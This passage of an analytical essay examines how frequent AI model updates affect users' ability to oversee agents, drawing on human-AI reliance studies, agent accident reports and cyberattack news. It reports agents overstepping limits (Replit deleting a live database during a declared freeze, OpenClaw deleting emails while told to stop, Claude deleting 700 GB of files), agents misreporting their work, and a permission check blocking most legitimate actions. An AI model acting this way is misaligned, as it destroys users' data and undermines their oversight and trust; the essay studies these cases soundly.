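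In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

In one of their examples, a better model can lead people to rely on more wrong answers. The old model gets all arithmetic right and everything else wrong. The new model also gets multivariable calculus right, but it still fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. Someone who tries the old model learns to use it only for arithmetic. People who see the new one solve multivariable calculus may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they do, and the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of the answers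 they rely on will be wrong.

The new model is right wherever the old one was, so the update is globally compatible by Bansal and colleagues' definition, with a score of 1. But with the payoffs from their box game, the user goes from earning 1.3 cents a question to losing 2.7 cents. An update that introduces no new errors can still leave users worse off if its new successes lead them to trust the system in too many cases.

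To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict how people's beliefs would change. They used its predictions to estimate how well people's confidence would match the actual answers of eight models. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the person's confidence that the answer will be right, each case scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

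Here α has nothing to do with Jovanovic and Nyarko's α. It sets how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. Each value corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is above α/(1 + α). The results, scaled so that 1 is perfect, include these:

| Confidence the user needs before relying on the model | Alpaca (small) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
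| Above 50% | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| Above 90% | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| Above 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| Above 99% | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when mistakes did little harm and the worst when they did great harm. The email user from earlier, who spends a minute checking a reply and loses an hour to a mistake, should skip the check only when more than 98% sure the reply is correct. GPT-4 was no longer the best model in that range.

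The result reflects only a small difference in how confident people would be in each model's wrong answers, though. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on that confidence, and hardly at all on how many wrong answers a model gives. The figures imply that people would be about 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and about 61% confident in Alpaca's. So GPT-4's mistakes were very slightly harder to anticipate, but it also made fewer of them. The estimate used 500 pairs of questions and predicted beliefs, so a difference this small could be noise.

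The experiment also gave people only one answer to generalise from, and no study seems to have repeated the measurement on models from 2025 or 2026. Those models make fewer mistakes, which might make the remaining ones easier to tolerate or harder to anticipate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) still describes generative AI as answering one question correctly and a similar-looking one confidently but wrongly. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that repeated use can't fully correct people's misjudgements of what AI can do. Both papers are theoretical, so the size of the problem with current agents remains unknown.

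In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether practice helps. They had people assign 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a human or ChatGPT 3.5, and showed them after each whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the problems marked blue and 23% of those marked green, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI, and following it would get 72% right overall.

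After all 60 problems, only 55% of participants chose that policy. Another 34% gave every problem to the AI, which gets 66% right. They had seen it succeed at problems most people find hard, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that they so expected it to be better at the easy ones too. All of these participants had used an AI with a name and a typing effect, like a commercial chatbot. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% chose the best policy and only 15% gave it every problem.

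If the default model is replaced after seven weeks, someone who delegates one task a day makes about 49 decisions about delegating to it, most of them with less feedback than in this experiment. Their belief that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for an AI comes from a lifetime of dealing with people, so it will carry over to every new version, whether or not it is true of any of them.

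### How much carry-over is enough

Users' knowledge of where an agent makes mistakes also mostly carries over. The Gemini update described earlier kept 94.3% of the old version's right answers, so a user who went on trusting the agent in the same cases would usually have been correct.

For someone who has stopped checking, though, "usually" may not be enough. If an update to the email user's agent lost as many right answers as the Gemini update did, about one in 18 of the replies they had safely left unchecked would now be wrong, well above the one in 60 at which checking becomes worthwhile. They would have to check all of those replies again, at least until they found out where the new mistakes were. For them to keep skipping the checks, the update would need a compatibility score above 0.983, even if the old version had made no mistakes in the replies they trusted.

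When a new version comes out, what users know about their own affairs still holds, and so do the instructions they base on it. But they may have to find out again how closely the new model follows those instructions.

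## Do oversight errors come from updates or from the difficulty of supervising?

A user makes an *oversight error* by approving, or failing to notice, an agent's action that they would have rejected had they understood it. If updates cause most of these errors, people should make few with an agent they know and many more just after it changes. If supervising an agent is hard in itself, they should make many even when it never changes. Several 2026 studies tested people with an unchanging agent and found many errors. There is much less evidence on what happens when the agent changes.

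### Checking finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that works in a web browser and shows its steps to the user.

In the first study, participants gave the agent everyday jobs. One was to calculate how much a family with two young children would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. On another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a restaurant order, but the cart held only two.

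None of these people had used Magentic-UI before, and many expected that with more time they would learn what it could do and where to check. One habit they could have learned was that the agent tended to make whichever assumption took the least effort. Some museum tickets cost less for Washington State residents. The agent assumed the user was a resident for a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, but not for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box. A regular user might learn to say where they live, but wouldn't know whether that was still necessary with the next version.

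In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using different summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the gap is only a rough guide to the summaries' effect. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers similarly treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

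For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the evidence for each item. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original interface and 77% with the new one. The published averages are detailed enough to work out the counts behind these percentages:

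| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more wrong answers with the new interface. They recognised wrong answers about 40 seconds sooner, but they were more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, the time saved could be chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger.

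These participants were also unusually thorough. They could use the web freely, and many checked an answer by doing the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life, where it would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

### Mistakes that nothing flags

With Magentic-UI, evidence of a mistake was usually somewhere on the screen. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do when everything on the screen suggests success.

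The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked less once a system had done well for a while, and some realised this only after something went wrong. One recalled becoming more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then had 36 people who knew some Python complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but broke a requirement, which Dissanayake and colleagues call a *silent defect*. For example, one program had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions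 that the automatic check covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually made some effort, as the researchers found by tracing how far each case got:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 |
| The participant did more than run the required check | 65 |
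| They tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Their test exposed the defect | 35 |
| They recognised it | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two by reading or editing the code without a targeted test.)

The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, is between checking something and checking something relevant. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. Knowing how an agent usually behaves should help most at this stage, because users would have a better idea of what to test. If so, an update would also harm oversight most here, although the study involved no updates.

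Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the evidence from Claude Code that knowing the task matters more than knowing the tool.

People also improved quickly when they learned what they had missed. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Because the second round had different tasks with different defects, participants had apparently learned to aim their tests better, not where this agent makes mistakes. That skill should remain useful after an update. However, ordinary users are seldom told what their checks missed.

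The benefit of seeing the agent fail may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the drop may well be smaller than it looks. But in Anthropic's test with 1,053 people, participants also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If success makes people careless, a user can become worse at supervising an agent because it works well.

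### The failures users expect to miss

Laboratory studies test defects that researchers thought of. To find out what goes wrong in practice, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from Reddit communities about AI for *Babysitting AI Agents*. Most of the posts were written by people interested in programming. A language model picked out 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a job in a way its user didn't expect, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 kinds. The most common was continuing to run without making progress, at 15% of reported failures, followed by ignoring an explicit instruction, at 13%. In another 10%, the agent misreported what it had done. For example, one user found that an agent hadn't updated a file it had reported updating.

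Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced agent users to each rate five kinds of failure. Participants tended to think that more serious failures were also harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control as very serious and hard to spot, and needless requests for permission as minor. These are opinions, and nobody tested whether participants would notice the failures. People may also rate a failure as serious partly because they think they would miss it.

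The same participants had trouble remembering failures. Before they saw any examples, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific occasion when an agent had let them down in this way. Of the 16 people who later rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, yet no participant had mentioned it unprompted. So even people who use agents constantly may know less about how agents fail than they think, which means an update has less knowledge to make outdated.

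The posts also span January 2025 to June 2026, a period when the models changed many times. Failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% of reported failures to 21%. The combined share for wasting resources, running on without progress and stopping too early rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. A person who learned in early 2025 to watch mainly for ignored instructions would have needed to change what they looked for. Better models may explain the shift, but people were probably also giving agents longer jobs, which offer more chances to get stuck. Because the figures combine many products and users, the shift could look gradual even if each product changed abruptly.

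### Does a better mental model help?

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested one version of the assumption that people who understand a system better supervise it better, and found the opposite.

Forty-eight people had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue the text. Half had first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half had watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers added a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions.

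The group that watched the longer video scored higher on questions about how the assistant works internally. But their letters had more language errors for their length, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, and they accepted more faulty suggestions per word. They also tended to find the assistant easier to use. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much.

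This result warrants caution. The researchers had predicted the reverse, and their eight-person pilot was consistent with that prediction. Native English speakers made up 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video and 10 of the 24 who saw the long one. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but the groups may have been too small to detect one. Judges rated the letters as equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

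More importantly, the longer video explained how the assistant worked, not where it made mistakes. It could hardly have explained where, because the researchers inserted the mistakes at random, whereas those in Bansal and colleagues' box game followed a rule. The cover-letter experiment gives providers a reason to doubt that explaining the technology will make users more careful. It doesn't show that knowing where an agent makes mistakes is useless, and this is the knowledge that an update can make outdated.

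### Visible and invisible failures

Knowing where a system fails is also different from *fluency*, the skill of instructing an AI system and checking its work. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked for the effects of fluency in about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The anonymous users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access.

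Potts and Sudhof call a failure *visible* if the user gives some sign of it, for instance by objecting to an answer. It is *invisible* if the conversation seems to end well but the user didn't get what they needed. The AI may have answered a slightly different question, or stated something false so confidently that the user accepted it.

The most fluent users had more failures. At least one occurred in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But 59% of the fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. These figures come from 20,969 conversations, because Potts and Sudhof left out two large batches of unusual ones. Converting them to a common base gives a clearer picture of what users missed:

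| Per 100 conversations (rounded) | Most fluent | Least fluent |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 36 | 76 |
| Only visible failure | 38 | 3 |
| Both visible and invisible failure | 12 | 1 |
| Only invisible failure | 14 | 21 |

The fluent users still had an invisible failure in about 26% of conversations, slightly more than the 21% among the least fluent. They also attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point difficulty scale compared with 1.5. When Potts and Sudhof controlled for difficulty, length and subject, greater fluency was associated with more success and more visible failures. So fluency seems to help people notice much of what goes wrong, but taking on harder work can offset that benefit.

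The labels should be treated with caution, though, because language models produced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's fluency, and a group of models judged whether and how the conversation had failed, with Claude Opus 4.6 making the final decision. Pushing back against an answer both counted towards fluency and made a failure visible, so some of the link between fluency and visible failure comes from the definitions. The rating also covered a single conversation rather than a person's whole history, so a skilled user who got a good answer at the first attempt had no reason to push back and could look like a beginner. This could explain part of the paradox.

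Chatbot users can read each answer before acting on it, but agent users have to decide how much to watch. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures from February 2026 showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more. New users let it run entirely without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% of the agent's turns to 9%.

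Anthropic attributes this to a change of strategy, which is plausible because about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or a correction. But users who approve every step can refuse an action without interrupting, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people changing a default they disliked. Interruption rates also don't show how many mistakes users let through without interrupting.

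In the same data, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked alone grew fairly steadily between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no sudden jumps when new models came out. If releases had shaken users' trust, the stretches might have become shorter after each one. But users who didn't notice a release would also have carried on as before, so the steady trend doesn't show whether their trust was well founded or outdated. The measure also covers only the longest 0.1% of turns, which come from some of the least ordinary users.

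### How much an update can add

The number of oversight errors depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often its user misses it. If *a* is the share of tasks the agent gets wrong and *m* is the share of those mistakes the user misses, the rate of oversight errors is

*E* = *a* × *m*.

Studies that keep the agent's version fixed measure the share of its errors that users miss. Participants missed 46% of the wrong answers from Magentic-UI and failed to fix 61% of the silent defects. An update usually makes the agent err less often, but users may miss a larger share of its errors for a while if they look for mistakes in the wrong places.

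Suppose an update cuts the agent's mistakes from 20% of tasks to 15%, as in the box game. The effect depends on how good the user's supervision was before:

| | Careless user | Skilled user |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mistakes missed before the update | 60% | 20% |
| Oversight errors per 100 tasks before | 12 | 4 |
| After, if the user misses the same share | 9 | 3 |
| After, if the user misses every mistake | 15 | 15 |
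| Share missed at which the update brings no benefit | 80% | 27% |

In the worst case, oversight errors could rise by a quarter for the careless user and almost quadruple for the skilled one. The skilled user loses the benefit of the better agent if they miss just 7 percentage points more of its mistakes.

The people in these studies missed about half of the mistakes or more, but the studies don't show how much updates matter for ordinary users. Most participants were using an unfamiliar system for an hour or so, and someone whose agent has just changed may be in much the same position. A miss rate of 61% could apply even to people who know their agent well, or only to people who are new to it. Updates make supervision much worse if people miss far fewer mistakes after two months with the same version, but have little effect if they still miss 60%.

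None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether oversight errors come from updates or from the difficulty of supervising. Dissanayake and colleagues found no benefit from experience with agents in general, but they didn't ask about experience with the agent in the test. Two months with a particular agent could help people find its mistakes even if general experience doesn't.

### Experiments that change the agent

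Apart from the 2019 box game, very few experiments have replaced an agent while people were using it. The closest recent study appears to be *Assessing Policy Updates*, in which 280 people trained an agent through five rounds of changes.

The agent moved around a small grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each round, participants watched it play and corrected its moves. The system then offered a replacement that better matched their corrections. One group only read that the agent had been updated. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the grid where they had just corrected the agent, some on a random grid, and some on a grid chosen to show the largest difference between the two.

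The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse. Even so, when the new version was worse across a range of grids, people who compared the versions on the familiar grid chose correctly only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 73% of the time. An update can evidently look fine on the task a person knows best and still be worse on others.

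This is good evidence that people have trouble judging an update, but it doesn't show how many errors they would then miss. Participants had caused each change themselves, so they had more reason than usual to expect an improvement. Every group also got an update in every round, so no comparison group had a stable agent. The task, set on a grid with lava, was also very different from managing an inbox.

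People may also carry their impressions of an AI from one situation to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people did three tasks with an AI. Those who ended one task with a higher opinion of its accuracy also began the next with a higher opinion, but by only about a third as much. Once the researchers accounted for people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy on the earlier task, its actual accuracy on that task had no further influence. The experiment changed the task and not the AI, so it can only suggest what happens after an update. If people treat a new version like a new task, they will start with a weaker form of their old opinion, whether or not that opinion was right.

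*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes the related argument that people take longer to recover from an update when they can't tell how the system's reasoning has changed. That seems likely, but the recovery time with a real agent is still unknown. No published experiment seems to have varied how often an agent changes and counted the mistakes its users miss.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

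Researchers could ask several hundred people without technical training to use an email agent every day for twelve weeks, and randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The first group would keep one version throughout, the second would get a new version after six weeks, and the third would get one every two weeks.

All versions would make mistakes equally often, but each would make different kinds of mistakes. One might confuse dates, while another might agree to requests too readily. The simplest method would be to run the same reliable model in every group and add the mistakes deliberately. Each participant would get the versions in a random order, so that no group happened to get the mistakes that are easiest to spot.

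Equal accuracy matters because real updates usually bring improvements along with new errors. If the new versions were more accurate, a group with frequent updates might make fewer oversight errors even though its members had become worse at supervising. With accuracy held constant, any difference between the groups would have to come from the updates' effect on the users. A provider could then compare any increase in errors with the improvement it expects from a real release.

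The planted mistakes would have to be rare, because people who see one every few minutes stay unusually alert. They would also have to be harmless, so the system would hold back any faulty email that a participant approved. Some days later it would tell the participant about the mistake, as they might find out in real life when a friend turns up on the wrong day. Without this feedback, participants could not learn where a version fails, so the study could not test whether an update makes that knowledge outdated.

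The main result would be the share of planted mistakes that each group caught in each week. Approval rates would be a poor measure because a high rate, such as the 97% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, could reflect either well-founded trust or carelessness. The researchers should also record how long people spend checking and how often they reject good work, since a user could catch every mistake by rejecting everything.

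The experiment would need more people than most of the studies above, but still a feasible number. Suppose each participant encounters two planted mistakes a week, 24 in all, and the experiment aims to detect a difference between missing 60% and missing 50% of them. If each person's results are moderately correlated across mistakes (0.2), each group needs about 90 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing individual weeks to see how fast people recover would require more people.

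If updates are the main cause, people who keep one version should catch more mistakes as the weeks pass, while the other groups should catch fewer after each change and then recover. The size of each drop and the recovery time could then replace the guesses about relearning in the earlier calculations. If the difficulty of supervising is the main cause, all three groups should miss about the same share of mistakes from the first week to the last.

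The group with the unchanging agent could also get worse at supervising it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study seemed to relax after a single success, and twelve weeks of mostly good work might have a stronger effect. An occasional update could then make people more careful, if they knew about it. To test this, the researchers could add a fourth group that keeps the same version but is told every two weeks that the agent may have changed.

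## Over-reliance, excessive permissions and deliberate misuse

"Misuse" of an AI agent can mean trusting it with work it is likely to get wrong, giving it more access than the user understands, or using it to harm someone else. Frequent updates matter a good deal for over-reliance, less for accidents caused by excessive permissions, and least for deliberate attacks, which depend more on how capable the available models are.

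### Too much trust and too little

Researchers who study automation use the word *misuse* for excessive trust. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined it as over-reliance on a machine, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too heavily on an automated navigation system, and when it malfunctioned, they let the ship drift off course for a day or more until it ran aground. Parasuraman and Riley called the opposite mistake *disuse*, in which people neglect a machine that would have helped them, for instance because it gave too many false alarms. Some paper mill operators, for example, rejected automatic controllers. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, noted that research had often found both misuse and disuse.

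A single update can cause both over-reliance and disuse. In the worst case calculated earlier for the box game, a worker who kept working the same way after the update earned $0.032 a case less than one who had relearned where the system failed. Over-reliance accounts for $0.024 of the difference, because the worker accepts wrong recommendations in 15 of every 100 cases, at a cost of $0.16 each. Disuse accounts for the other $0.008, because the worker does 20 of every 100 cases by hand that the new version gets right, and each would have earned $0.04.

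Over-reliance costs three times as much here, but disuse may last longer. A user who trusts an agent too much will probably run into a mistake eventually, while one who never gives it a task gets no sign that it can now do it. If the worker learned to reject the wrong recommendations but never tried the new version on the boxes that the old one got wrong, average earnings would recover only to $0.026 a case, compared with $0.032 before the update.

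Updates can also cause disuse by adding false alarms, as when a newer model made Claude Code's permission check block most legitimate actions. Few people would put up with that for long. If they turned the check off, this disuse would lead to misuse of the agent, because they would be relying on it alone.

Parasuraman and Riley also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how well people can do the part that remains. They warned that this encourages both misuse and disuse. The term would fit a provider that replaces a model without considering what its users have learned, but applying it to every change would be unfair. Anthropic, for example, tested how well people reviewed an agent's actions before it changed its default.

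Parasuraman and Riley say that a machine's reliability and consistency both affect how well people monitor it. An update can change both overnight. But people also over-rely on machines that nobody has updated, as the ship's crew did, so updates can explain only part of over-reliance.

### Agents with too much access

The damage an over-trusted agent can do depends on what it can access. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds apps. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing on the live system should change, but the agent still had the access to change it.

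Lemkin's inexperience with the tool explains more of this accident than any update does. He wrote about Replit on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and found the deletion on the ninth day of his experiment. He had kept using the agent despite knowing a fair amount about how it failed. Tom's Hardware recounts that he had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", yet still seemed positive about the tool at the end of the eighth day.

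He knew less about how to undo the damage. The agent told him that the data was gone for good, and he seems to have believed it at first. Replit's quick-start guide, as The Stack pointed out, described how to return to an earlier state. He tried this despite the agent's advice and recovered the data, according to the technology blogger Vanlightly. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company introduced separate databases and safer rollbacks (Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists the fixes). Those fixes were updates too, and a company that updated its product only once a year would have left other customers exposed for longer.

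OpenClaw, an open-source agent, became popular so quickly in late January 2026 that few users can have had much experience with it. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using it at the end of that month to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

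A few well-made news digests gave Boyd very little evidence of how the agent would handle his messages. He blamed the software, which he called "half-baked" and "glued together haphazardly". That is a reasonable complaint about rushed releases, but the product was new to him, so he had no long experience with it that an update could make outdated.

Specialist knowledge didn't prevent a similar accident three weeks later. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had connected OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to ask for approval before acting. OpenClaw lost her instruction when it summarised the older parts of the conversation. TechBriefly (2026) reported that it deleted more than 200 emails while she typed commands such as "Stop don't do anything". She had to go to the Mac mini it was running on to shut it down, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

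Such an agent normally summarises long conversations, so Yue's accident could also have happened without an update. She and Lemkin had both set a limit in words but left the agent able to break it. If OpenClaw had had read-only access to her mail, the emails would have been safe whichever model it ran on and whatever its summary left out.

### A model that changed in the middle of a job

An accident in August 2026 followed a change of model. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer who often uses agents, asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. Fable started a second copy of itself to look for problems in the script. Anthropic's safety system flagged the script as risky and switched the work to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. While testing the script, Opus 4.8 deleted 700 GB of Guillemot's files, including a week's work, according to Tom's Hardware's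 *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch may have contributed to the accident. That is plausible, since an older model took over a dangerous job halfway through, but Fable might have made the same mistake. Fewer releases probably wouldn't have prevented the accident, because the safety system could have switched models in the same way in a month when Anthropic released nothing.

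Guillemot blamed "Fable" in his own post, which Campbell (2026) shared on Mastodon. He may have been using the name loosely, but users naturally blame the model they picked from the menu, and they may then learn to distrust the wrong version.

The case closest to an ordinary user involves William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported on 6 November 2026 that the files were still recoverable through Dropbox.

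Anthropic had begun making auto mode the default in most Claude apps in the last week of October, and this change may have contributed to the accident. Confirming that would require knowing when the accident happened, which mode Baude was using, and whether he would have refused the deletion if Claude had asked him.

An accident soon after an update is weak evidence that the update caused it. If a default version lasts ten weeks, a fifth of all accidents will happen within two weeks of an update even if updates have no effect. To test for an effect, researchers would need to collect records of accidents with known dates and versions and check whether clearly more than a fifth fell in those two weeks. If the true share were two fifths, about 36 cases would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

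The well-known cases are a poor sample for this purpose. Lemkin, Boyd, Yue and Guillemot all work in technology, and people noticed their posts because the losses were spectacular or the victims should have known better. Someone who loses a folder of holiday photos is less likely to post about it, and may not know which model did it.

Frequent releases may do more harm by encouraging people to grant more access. New versions come with better test scores and more apps to connect, and a user who is pleased with one task may well add another. If an update halves the chance that an agent destroys something, but the user responds by letting it change three times as much data, the expected loss rises by half. None of the accidents above shows this happening after an update, but Boyd's step from news digests to private messages shows how easily access grows.

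### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

People who use agents to attack others are a different problem, because the agent may be doing exactly what its user wants. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), by three officials at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

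The officials wrote that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the officials had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attacks are "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

The phrase "a marked rise" gives no figure, and the other evidence is mixed. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, Kobie (2026) reported in December that some firms have turned away business because they can't keep up with the increase in attacks. Those firms cite AI as the cause, but not all firms agree.

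In early November, NCSC officials said that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the agency reported a rise that had begun in September. Both statements can be true if AI is helping companies fix newly discovered flaws while attackers exploit old ones that organisations never fixed.

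The latest releases seem to have played a small part in these attacks. The security company CrowdStrike is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said open models such as the Chinese-made DeepSeek can serve these groups well: "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome." If older models are good enough, attackers could carry on even if every company stopped releasing new ones.

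That is less reassuring about the longer run, because today's new models will be old in a year or two. On 1 December the NCSC warned of a "significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. It told organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

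This warning is about how capable models are becoming, which is different from how often a provider changes them. If a company combined a year's progress into one release instead of six, attackers would wait longer for some of the improvements and then get them all at once. But for the user of an email agent, six releases could mean relearning the agent six times.

### Who can use a new model first

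Attackers may still benefit more from each release because they can use a new model without knowing it well. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a similar argument about AI in general, made in September by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture. An attacker can see whether an attempt worked and usually loses little if it didn't. Defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded, and a bad fix to a live system can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to consider each action and answer for it.

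The same reasoning that applied to the box game shows how much this matters. If a right action gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, it pays to let an agent act when its chance of being right is above

*L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

In the game, the break-even success rate was 80%. With invented ratios, it is about 1% for an attacker who loses a hundredth as much from a failure as they gain from a success, and about 95% for a defender whose bad fixes do 20 times as much harm as good ones prevent. An attacker can therefore try a new model on the day it appears, while a defender, or a household that lets an agent answer its landlord, first has to find out where the model fails.

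Defenders have advantages too. The security company NCC Group argues that defenders can use the most capable models more easily, because attackers have to hide what they are doing. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI could help defenders strengthen their systems, investigate threats and automate some of their responses. AI is already helping them find flaws. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that in a single month the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its kernel, the core of the operating system.

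But organisations still have to install the fixes, and Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found by AI appears to have caused some recent outages. Fast releases help defenders most when they can test a new model before relying on it and install its fixes without breaking anything.

Ordinary users mostly depend on companies to find and fix flaws, but they decide what to connect to their agents, and what they leave connected can help an attacker. In January more than 1,800 OpenClaw installations were open to the internet and leaking passwords and access keys, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026). The NCSC now warns that attackers can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Someone who tried OpenClaw that month and left it running may face a greater risk each time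 attackers get a better model, even if their own agent never changes.

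## Do faster releases concentrate power among skilled users?

Some people master a new version of an agent within days, while others still rely on habits they formed two versions ago. A quick learner's lead doesn't harm anyone else when the agent only sorts newsletters, but it can when two people's agents bargain over the same car, or when one firm's staff get far more out of their agents than a competitor's staff do. Frequent releases could turn a modest difference in learning speed into a lasting difference in power.

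Power here can mean higher income, an advantage in bargaining, or political influence. Economists can say the most about income, because they have spent decades trying to explain why American wages became more unequal as computers spread.

### Why fast change can favour quick learners

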